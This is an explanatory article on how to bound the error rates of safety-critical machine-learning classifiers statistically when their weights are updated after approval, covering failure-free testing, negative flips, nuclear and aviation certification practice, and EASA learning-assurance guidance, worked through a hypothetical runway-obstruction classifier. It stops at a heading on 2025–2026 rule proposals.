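# Statistical verification of safety-critical classifiers that change after deployment

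## What does a statistical test of a classifier establish, and what does an update change?

Statistical verification of a classifier means finding, from a sample of test cases, an upper limit on how often the classifier errs in use. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as camera images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights, often millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. No engineer writes the rule a trained network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so nobody can check it line by line. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, and that this makes test evidence more important.

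A passed test gives a bound for one set of weights under one set of operating conditions. Manufacturers can keep training a network after approval, often on images the product has collected, and install the new weights. This update replaces the weights in the field, so the existing test report describes a classifier that is no longer in service.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier with two possible outputs can give an alarm when nothing is there (a false positive) or give none when something is (a false negative, or miss). These errors are rarely equally harmful. In safety-critical use, a low false-negative rate typically matters more than a low false-positive rate, as *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) notes of classifiers that predict unsafe states. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, which is most misleading when danger is rare. If one runway in a hundred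 has something on it, a device that always shows "clear" is 99% accurate but misses every obstruction.

Safety claims therefore bound the two errors separately. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, did this in a small simulation with 200 test points per class. The classifier got 2.5% of all points wrong, but the estimated upper bounds on the error rates were 7.3% in one direction and 9.8% in the other. Medicine likewise uses two separate measures, sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients whom a test flags (one minus the miss rate), and specificity, which is the share of healthy patients whom it passes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, explain that this pair is preferred because neither measure tends to depend on how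 common the disease is. Their example is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans, with 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

Records that don't distinguish between types of error can lead an assessor to regain confidence in a classifier on too little evidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a driving monitor that fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. An assessor who accounts for the type of failure may need about 10¹³ further correct classifications to regain 95% confidence in the monitor's accuracy. One who ignores the type needs about a thousand times fewer.

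### A hypothetical runway classifier

As a hypothetical example, a landing crew uses a camera classifier to check whether the runway ahead is occupied. The *Concept Paper*, machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes similar applications among its use cases, namely a visual landing guidance system and the detection of debris on runways. A miss may end in a collision, while a false alarm leads to a go-around, which takes extra fuel and time and has some risk of its own.

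The manufacturer must show at 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 1 in 1,000 occupied runways. The manufacturer releases new weights every month.

Each approach to an occupied runway is a *demand*, an occasion on which the classifier must give the right answer. The *miss rate* is the probability that it makes the dangerous error on a random demand. Reliability engineers call the same quantity for a whole system its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. Approaches to empty runways do not affect the miss rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives a similar example with stop signs. To bound how often a car overlooks them, the tester needs only a representative sample of images that contain one. The paper's worked example uses 100,000 such images and requires fewer than 149 misses. False alarms need their own limit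 and a second test, on clear runways.

### The inference in symbols

Write *w* for the weights and *f_w* for the classifier that they define. Write *P* for the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the classifier meets in service; for the miss rate, only the part that belongs to occupied runways matters. Then

R(*w*, *P*) = Pr[ *f_w*(X) = "clear" ], with X a random demand from *P*.

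Nobody can observe R(*w*, *P*) directly. The tester draws *n* demands from *P*, independently of one another, and counts the misses, K. Under independence K follows a binomial distribution with parameters *n* and R(*w*, *P*), and from K and *n* the tester computes an *upper confidence bound* U by a procedure that satisfies

Pr[ U < R(*w*, *P*) ] ≤ 0.05, whatever the true value of R(*w*, *P*).

The classifier passes if U ≤ 0.001, and 2,995 demands without a miss are enough to meet that threshold. A classifier whose true miss rate exceeds 0.001 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

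Most of the practical work is in obtaining test cases that are draws from *P*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each case to appear in the test with the same probability as in real operation. Airports do not make occupied runways available for testing in those proportions, and a test team that stages obstructions will probably stage too many in daylight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting the test cases into classes, modelling how often each class occurs in service, and re-weighting the results accordingly, which makes the bound depend on the accuracy of the model.

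Two assumptions hold the inference together. *Independence* means that the result of one test case carries no information about the result of another, given the error rate. *Stationarity* means that neither the operational profile nor the right answer to a given input changes over time. Everyday events disturb different parts of the formula:

| Event | What it alters | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
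| The manufacturer installs new weights | *w* becomes *w′* | The miss rate in service is R(*w′*, *P*); the test bounded R(*w*, *P*) |
| The airline adds an airport | *P* becomes *P′* | The miss rate in service is R(*w*, *P′*) |
| The tester counts video frames from one approach as separate demands | Independence of the draws | *n* overstates the evidence |
| The authority rules that a hovering drone counts as an obstruction | The right answers | Some "clear" outputs become misses, with the same weights and the same images |

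The easiest mistake is to count each video frame as a separate observation. At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds of a single approach yield 3,000 images, more than the required number, but they all show one runway with one obstruction in one kind of light. Salako and Muhammad therefore count each classifier decision, not each camera sample, as one observation. Even then, they call independence "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions in one drive may be correlated. They also tie each observation to a software version and a narrow set of conditions, and restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment.

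### What 95% confidence means

Zhao and colleagues explain the classical meaning of confidence for failure-free testing: 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 means that a classifier with a higher miss rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below that bound. The 5% describes the procedure over many repetitions, and any particular bound either lies above the true miss rate or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that even the long-run figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct.

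*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the usual misreading of a confidence bound to confusing what is known before the test with what is known after it. The procedure has a known chance of producing a valid bound before the test is run, but classical theory does not assign a probability to the validity of the particular bound obtained. This mistake is hard to eliminate. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that some empirical studies had themselves presented doubtful wordings as the correct interpretation.

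The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 candidate versions, of which 900 have a true miss rate of 0.0012, above the limit, and 100 have a rate of 0.0005, below it. Each version faces 2,995 demands and passes only if it misses none. About 25 of the bad versions and 22 of the good ones pass, so more than half of the accepted versions break the limit, even though the test worked as designed and fewer than 3% of the bad versions passed. If 900 versions were good and 100 bad, about 201 good versions and 3 bad ones would pass, and only about 1.3% of the accepted versions would break the limit, although each would have passed the same test with the same result.

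The probability that an accepted version meets the limit (about 48% in one case and 99% in the other) is a Bayesian quantity, so computing it requires a prior, a probability distribution over miss rates that describes what was credible before the test. Here, the prior was the mix of good and bad candidates, but for a real classifier nobody knows that mix. Zhao and colleagues warn against choosing a prior for mathematical convenience, because when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion is highly sensitive to assumptions that nobody has justified. Their remedy is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few defensible beliefs and derives the worst conclusion compatible with them.

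### Why even a small update voids the bound

Let the manufacturer replace *w* by *w′*. The old and new miss rates are related by

R(*w′*, *P*) = R(*w*, *P*) + N − G,

where N is the probability that the new weights miss a demand that the old weights caught, and G the probability that they catch one that the old weights missed. The acceptance test bounded R(*w*, *P*). It contains no information about N, because the new weights never faced a test demand.

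This argument applies to changes of any size. Changing one weight in the seventh decimal place may well leave every output the same, in which case the old bound still holds for the new classifier. But someone has to show that the outputs are the same, and the old test record is not enough to show this. "Void" here therefore means unproven, not necessarily false.

The table gives an invented example of what can go wrong. It shows the expected number of errors in a million approaches, of which 10,000 end at an occupied runway.

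| What is on the runway | Approaches | Errors, old weights | Errors, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 990,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Aircraft | 6,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Vehicles with a beacon | 3,900 | 2 | 0 |
| Unlit vehicles at dusk | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,905 | 4,991 |

Overall accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.5%. The new weights halve the false alarms and do better on aircraft and on vehicles with beacons. But they miss 40 of the 100 unlit vehicles, while the old weights missed none, and the overall miss rate rises from 0.0005 to 0.0041, four times the limit. A developer who checked only accuracy would have shipped this update. If the new weights had missed only 4 of the unlit vehicles, the overall miss rate would have stayed at 0.0005, within the limit, and the weakness would have gone unnoticed until the classifier was used at an airport where such vehicles are common.

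When an update makes a classifier wrong on an input it used to get right, machine-learning researchers call the error a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, swapping one copy for the other makes about 5% of all answers newly wrong without changing the accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still made 3% of the answers newly wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) tested an update to a larger network with twice as many categories. The error rate on the old categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images flipped from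 right to wrong.

These figures do not carry over to a runway classifier, because the networks err on a fifth to a third of their images and the researchers trained the replacements from scratch, which Ricci and colleagues describe as the hardest case. The rate of negative flips cannot exceed the new classifier's error rate, so a very accurate classifier has few of them, but its accuracy still has to be proved. Special training can reduce negative flips but does not eliminate them. Yan and colleagues cut them from 6.44% to 2.35%, at nearly the same error rate, by rewarding the new network for agreeing with the old one where the old one was right. It is also hard to predict which answers an update will make wrong. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which individual answers will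 get worse.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the old bound in some systems. Zhao and colleagues assume a constant failure rate only for a "finalised" version in unchanging conditions, but they allow that this assumption may serve as a first approximation for a vehicle whose learned parts evolve, if a separate safety subsystem without machine learning catches most of those parts' failures. The failure rate of the whole vehicle may then stay roughly constant. They caution that new weights also change which failures the subsystem has to catch. The argument does not apply to the runway classifier, because the requirement covers the classifier's own misses.

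### Locked, released in versions, or learning in service

Deployed classifiers fall into three regimes, depending on how often *w* changes and who decides. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical devices. A *locked* classifier keeps its weights after approval. According to Healthcare Dive, all AI devices on the market were locked when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first finalised its guidance on planned changes to them in December 2024. The guidance, whose current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), lets a manufacturer obtain approval in advance for changes it describes. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says the guidance covers devices ranging from mostly locked ones with periodic updates to ones that update continuously. The National Law Review notes that it also distinguishes modifications that need a human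 step from those that the software implements by itself.

For a locked classifier, R(*w*, *P*) is a single number as long as *P* holds still, and one test can bound it.

A manufacturer who releases versions one at a time, like the maker of the runway classifier, produces a sequence *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂, ..., each with its own miss rate. The classifier is effectively locked between releases, so the manufacturer can use an *update acceptance test*, a statistical test that the proposed weights must pass before they replace the fielded ones. Feng and colleagues, who give monthly proposals as an example, let the developer change anything, including the inputs, so they treat every modification as an entirely separate model.

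Weights that learn continually in service leave no such pause. If the device adjusts its weights after every landing, *w*₁ handles the first demand, *w*₂ handles the second, and the *n* outcomes no longer share one miss rate. Counting misses then supports at best a claim about the average of R(*w*₁, *P*) to R(*wₙ*, *P*), which can be acceptable even while the latest values are rising. The weights that will handle the next demand have no test results. A manufacturer can avoid this by letting a copy learn in the background, then freezing and testing it before installing it, so the classifier again changes one version at a time.

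## How many test cases does it take to bound the error rate of a fixed classifier?

The cheapest way to show that a locked classifier meets its limit is a test that it must pass without a single miss. Reliability engineers call this a *failure-free test*. If the true miss rate is *p*, the classifier gets one random demand right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* independent demands right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a classifier at the limit to pass with probability at most α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and so chooses *n* to satisfy

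(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, that is, *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2,994.2 at 95% confidence, so the test needs 2,995 demands. At 99% confidence it needs 4,603. A classifier with a miss rate above *p* is even less likely to pass, so these test sizes are also sufficient for any higher miss rate.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The requirement then simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Conversely, *n* demands without a miss put the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*, so 300 such demands support a claim of 1 in 100 but no lower. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Each tenfold improvement in reliability takes ten times as many demands, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about half as many again.

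In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) tabulates these requirements and warns that they hold only under strict conditions. The tester must detect every failure, including those masked by another fault. The software must also start each demand in the same state, so that earlier demands cannot influence later ones. Even then, a hidden dependence can invalidate the result. Ladkin describes a developer who had assured assessors that its software did not use GPS signals. The software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

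### Allowing for misses

Testers also need a bound for classifiers that have missed something. The exact binomial bound, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for any count. If the classifier misses *k* of *n* demands, the upper bound U is the miss rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

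where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* demands out of *n*. With *k* = 0 only one term remains, and the formula reduces to the failure-free test. The bound lies well above the observed rate when misses are few. Three misses in 2,995 demands is an observed rate of 1 in 1,000, but U is about 2.6 in 1,000.

To accept a classifier that may miss once, the tester needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

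which at *p* = 0.001 takes 4,742 demands, 58% more than the failure-free test.

The tester has to fix the number of allowed misses before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 2,995 demands, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4,742 demands, accepting the classifier if there are no more misses. A classifier exactly at the limit passes this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it can pass with no misses in 2,995 demands or with one miss in 4,742.

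### The risk to the manufacturer

The 5% limits the *consumer's risk*, the probability that a bad classifier passes. The manufacturer bears the *producer's risk*, the probability that a good classifier fails, which is large when a single miss fails the classifier. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001 still fails about a quarter of the time. To pass with 95% probability, a classifier would need a miss rate of about 1 in 58,000, far below the limit.

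The only way to reduce this risk without weakening the bound is to test more and allow some misses:

| Misses allowed | Demands needed | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 0.0005 | Chance of passing at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 99.9% |

All four tests give the same protection against a classifier at the limit. Which one suits a manufacturer depends on how good the classifier probably is and how serious a wrongful rejection would be. If a manufacturer tested an update every month and each had a true miss rate of 0.0001, the failure-free test would still wrongly reject about three of the twelve each year.

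### Collecting occupied runways

Ordinary traffic supplies test cases slowly, because only occupied runways count towards *n*. If the runway is occupied on one approach in a hundred, a tester who records 2,995 ordinary approaches collects about 30 test cases. If the classifier misses none of them, the bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, almost a hundred times the limit. Collecting 2,995 test cases would take about 300,000 approaches. An airline with 10,000 approaches a month would need two and a half years, and by then the manufacturer would have replaced the weights about thirty times. Real obstructions are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred, so collection would take even longer.

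The manufacturer will therefore have to stage obstructions or simulate them. Nuclear engineers also cannot put a reactor through a series of accidents to test its shutdown software, so they feed the software inputs from a model of the plant. May, Hughes and Lunn point out in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (1995) that such a model must also match the operational profile. A runway simulator that does not match it could render every vehicle perfectly and still give the wrong bound.

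### Where testing runs out

Engineers state a requirement per demand when a system acts only occasionally, and usually as a failure rate per hour when it is in continuous control, like an aircraft's flight computer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known example, the requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They don't regard this as excessive, because the probability that the failure happens at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is still about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

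At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of *t* hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*). The failure-free test requires e^(−λ*t*) ≤ 0.05, or *t* ≥ 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly roughly 100 million hours in its lifetime, so the test would need the lifetime flying hours of thirty such fleets, with no failure and no change to the software.

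Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a failure. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. At that rate, one unit on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten. One failure is also not enough to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 1%, that takes three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 units.

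Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation. Take an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has watched the system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it survives a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* = *t*₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours. (This is less than the 3 billion above because even odds are a weaker claim than a 95% bound.) With less data than that, the prior determines the result. An observer who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

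These durations assume that testing runs at the speed of operation. Butler and Finelli also considered systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure at the 10⁻⁹ target is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years at one input an hour, and 16 days at one a month. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because the application fixes the input rate, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and someone has to check every answer.

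A shortage of images, rather than computing time, would limit the testing of a runway classifier, because demands on it are infrequent and a computer can process a stored image in a fraction of a second. To support a claimed error rate of 10⁻⁹ per demand, the tester would need 3 billion independent, correctly labelled scenes of occupied runways.

### Why debugging records and redundant versions do not close the gap

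Programs usually become more reliable as programmers find and fix their faults. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failures seen so far and extrapolates it to the latest version, so the whole debugging history counts as evidence. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target for a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, after 23 fixes. But each fault is rarer than the one before, and just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

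Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. At its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. At the 130th, the ratio was about 70. Testing soon finds the faults that cause frequent failures. Those that remain are hard to find, and fixing any one of them improves reliability little. In one set of data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

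Extrapolation also assumes that the last fix worked. But a fix is an update that may introduce new errors, even serious ones, and the earlier record does not cover them. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical systems, whatever the target. He recommends treating a program as new after each fix.

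Redundancy seems more promising, because engineers build very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by running several in parallel. In software, separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3*p*². Butler and Finelli's example has *p* = 10⁻⁶ per run, which gives 3 × 10⁻¹² for the system, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. A tester could establish the 10⁻⁶ for each version with 3 million failure-free runs, which would take 35 days at that rate.

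Unless the versions are assumed to fail independently, the failure probability of the three-version system could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. To narrow the range, the tester would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input. That probability must be as small as the target for the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. A shorter test with no joint failures is weak evidence of independence. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and a tester who inferred independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

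The experimental evidence is against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which applies even if the teams share no mistakes.

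Suppose 1% of occupied runways are hard to read, and each of two neural networks misses a tenth of those and no others. Each network then has a miss rate of 0.001. Even if their errors on the hard runways are unrelated, both networks miss the same runway at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If their errors were independent across all occupied runways, the rate would be one in a million.

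Using several versions may still be worthwhile, since the experiments show some gain over a single version, but nobody can say how large the gain is in a given case. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) call claims of extremely high reliability that rest on complete independence "not believable" in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a British study group on nuclear safety. Aviation's software guidance avoids the problem by setting no numerical target for software errors and relying on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient.

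### A target within reach: Sizewell B

The alternative is to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. At the British nuclear station Sizewell B, for example, the primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. It has to act only when the reactor enters a potentially dangerous state, so its reliability requirement is expressed as a probability of failure on demand. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

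The original requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Littlewood, the experts who weighed the evidence agreed that it supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed that 10⁻³ was enough. Demonstrating 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, while 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. Even at ten minutes per simulated demand, the smaller test would take 32 days.

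The 10⁻³ figure, however, came from expert judgement, not statistical testing. The tests behind the licensing decision were intensive, but they were not statistically representative of operational demands, so the experts could not compute a bound from them. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of the larger size only after licensing.

The hard-wired backup allows a stronger claim for the two systems together. Littlewood makes the cautious assumption that a backup with any design fault at all will fail exactly when the primary system does. If the existence of such a fault is independent of the primary's failures, then

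Pr[both fail] = Pr[primary fails] × Pr[backup has a fault].

If a primary system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and its backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶, which is too low to demonstrate feasibly by testing the combination directly. The multiplication also assumes independence, which Littlewood finds more plausible here than between two complex programs. The backup must be simple enough that engineers can hope to prove it correct, which rules out a second neural network.

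Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats 10⁻⁴ as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for any single computer-based safety system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) highly recommends statistical testing, but as support for a case that should rest primarily on deterministic methods. Those methods provide little evidence about a neural network.

University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that the energy company EDF proposes to run 50,000 tests on the final release of the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a newer British station. If that release passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure probability will be about 0.00009 at 99% confidence, just below the regulator's ceiling of 10⁻⁴.

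## How does aviation certify a learned classifier, and may it change in service?

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince the aviation authority that dangerous failures are rare enough. Safety engineers list the aircraft's *failure conditions*, such as the loss of all airspeed displays, put each in a severity class according to its effects, and show that it happens no more often than the class allows. European and American guidance for large aircraft uses the figures below. The last two columns come from DO-178C, aviation's software standard.

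| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
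| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Authorities worked out the strictest figure from accident statistics. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The authorities then assumed, without an actual count, a round figure of about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

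The runway classifier's miss rate would be one factor in such a calculation. Suppose the runway is occupied on one approach in a hundred and each flight lasts an hour. A classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 occupied runways would then miss an obstruction on one flight in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If every miss led to a collision, that would be 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, the crew and the air traffic controller would have to notice all but one in 10,000 of the obstructions that the classifier misses. If only one approach in 100,000 met an occupied runway, they could overlook one in ten of those obstructions. They may not manage even that, because people also find it hard to see an unlit vehicle at dusk.

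### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers know how often a hydraulic pump fails because they have records of thousands of pumps wearing out. They combine such rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a given failure condition. Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not through wear, and every copy fails on the same input. Since inputs arrive more or less at random, engineers could still assign the program a failure probability, but confirming 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would take hundreds of thousands of years. Safety assessments therefore leave software errors out of the numerical calculation.

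DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it as ED-12C. A program's level depends on the most severe failure condition it could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. Most of the objectives concern the development work and its records. Developers write down the requirements, trace the code to them, test each requirement, and measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and 30 of the 71 objectives need an independent check.

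DO-178C explicitly rules out reading a software level as a failure rate, so a safety engineer can't enter 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree just because a program meets level A. Meeting the objectives also doesn't prove that the requirements were sensible. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software did what its requirements specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

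This kind of evidence is weaker still for a learned classifier. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that developers can trace a neural network's weights to requirements only to a limited extent. Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

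### Service history and software changes

DO-178C lets an applicant, the company seeking approval, offer *product service history* in place of some of the usual evidence. The authority decides how much credit to give by considering how long the software has been in use, how closely that use resembles the proposed use, how reliably operators reported problems, how many errors occurred, and how much the software changed during that time.

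The runway classifier would earn little credit on these terms, since each version serves for only a month. The airline's 10,000 approaches in that month include only about 100 demands, so even with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3%. Reports of misses may also be incomplete, because a crew that spots an obstruction in time may never report that the classifier missed it.

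When a developer changes approved software, DO-178C requires an analysis of what the change affects. The developer follows the flow of data and control through the program, checks the timing, and traces the altered code to its requirements. The developer must then re-verify everything the change affects, but can reuse the existing evidence for the rest. The applicant must also classify the change to the aircraft or equipment as minor or major. A change with an appreciable effect on reliability or operational characteristics is major and needs a more extensive approval.

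This works well for ordinary programs, because a developer can often prove that a correction to the fuel display cannot affect the autopilot. But retraining a network may alter every weight, and each weight can influence the output for any image. A developer analysing the change would then have to conclude that it affects the whole classifier.

DO-178C lets developers keep *parameter data*, such as the settings for a particular aircraft configuration, in a separate file and verify a new file without repeating all the tests of the program. A file of weights could qualify in form, but the developer must also show that the values in the file are correct. No requirement gives the correct value of a weight, so the only meaningful check is to test the classifier's answers again.

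### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's response is *learning assurance*, which extends the usual process to data and training. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. An early EASA research project added a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying the result, which makes a W. After training, the developer installs the model on the aircraft's computer and checks that it behaves as it did in the laboratory.

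EASA published its first concept paper as guidance in December 2021. After manufacturers proposed neural networks in certification projects, EASA gave the guidance legal force in individual projects through a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The condition required applicants to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the paper. EASA published the second concept paper in March 2024, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what its objectives mean for an applicant.

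The applicant must provide quantifiable bounds on the model's *generalisation*, its performance on inputs outside its training data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this typically takes both extensive testing and theory, such as measures of the model's complexity. The performance tests must use independent datasets that reflect operating conditions.

A short calculation explains why independence matters so much. Suppose a network classifies all *n* of its training images correctly. One particular network with a miss rate above *p* would do this with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−*pn*). But training chose this network because it did well on those images, so the bound has to allow for every network that training could have chosen. If there are M of them, the probability that any bad one gets all the images right is at most M e^(−*pn*). Keeping this below α takes

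*n* ≥ (ln M + ln(1/α)) / *p*.

A network with a million 8-bit weights has M = 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 5.5 million. At *p* = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the developer would need about 5.5 billion images of occupied runways. If the images played no part in training or choosing the network, M is 1 and the formula reduces to the rule of three, which requires about 3,000 images.

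A bound from 5.5 billion images would cover all M settings, and so would also cover an update, provided the new weights classified every one of those images correctly, whereas the bound from 3,000 images covers only the network tested on them. Theorists have derived tighter bounds than this simple one, but EASA has not settled which methods it will accept. *MLEAP*, a research project that EASA commissioned, studied ways to assess generalisation, yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives.

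EASA also expects the system to record data in service so that the applicant can keep reassessing safety and investigators can use the records after an accident. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance and *data drift*, a gradual change in the inputs. The paper sets no threshold for drift beyond which a classifier must stop operating.

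Updates need fresh justification. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that if the applicant changes the development environment or the computer that runs the model, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and an impact analysis must determine which objectives to reassess. New weights change the classifier's behaviour more directly than a new processor does, so they should need at least as much justification.

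EASA will not initially accept models that learn in operation. The model must come from *offline supervised learning*, in which the developer trains it on labelled examples before installation and then freezes it. EASA also excludes machine-learned components at levels A and B for now. The runway classifier could therefore qualify only if a miss were at worst a major failure. The argument for that rating is that the crew also look at the runway. That argument weakens if they come to rely on the classifier and look less carefully, and EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much.

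### The rule proposals of 2025 and 2026

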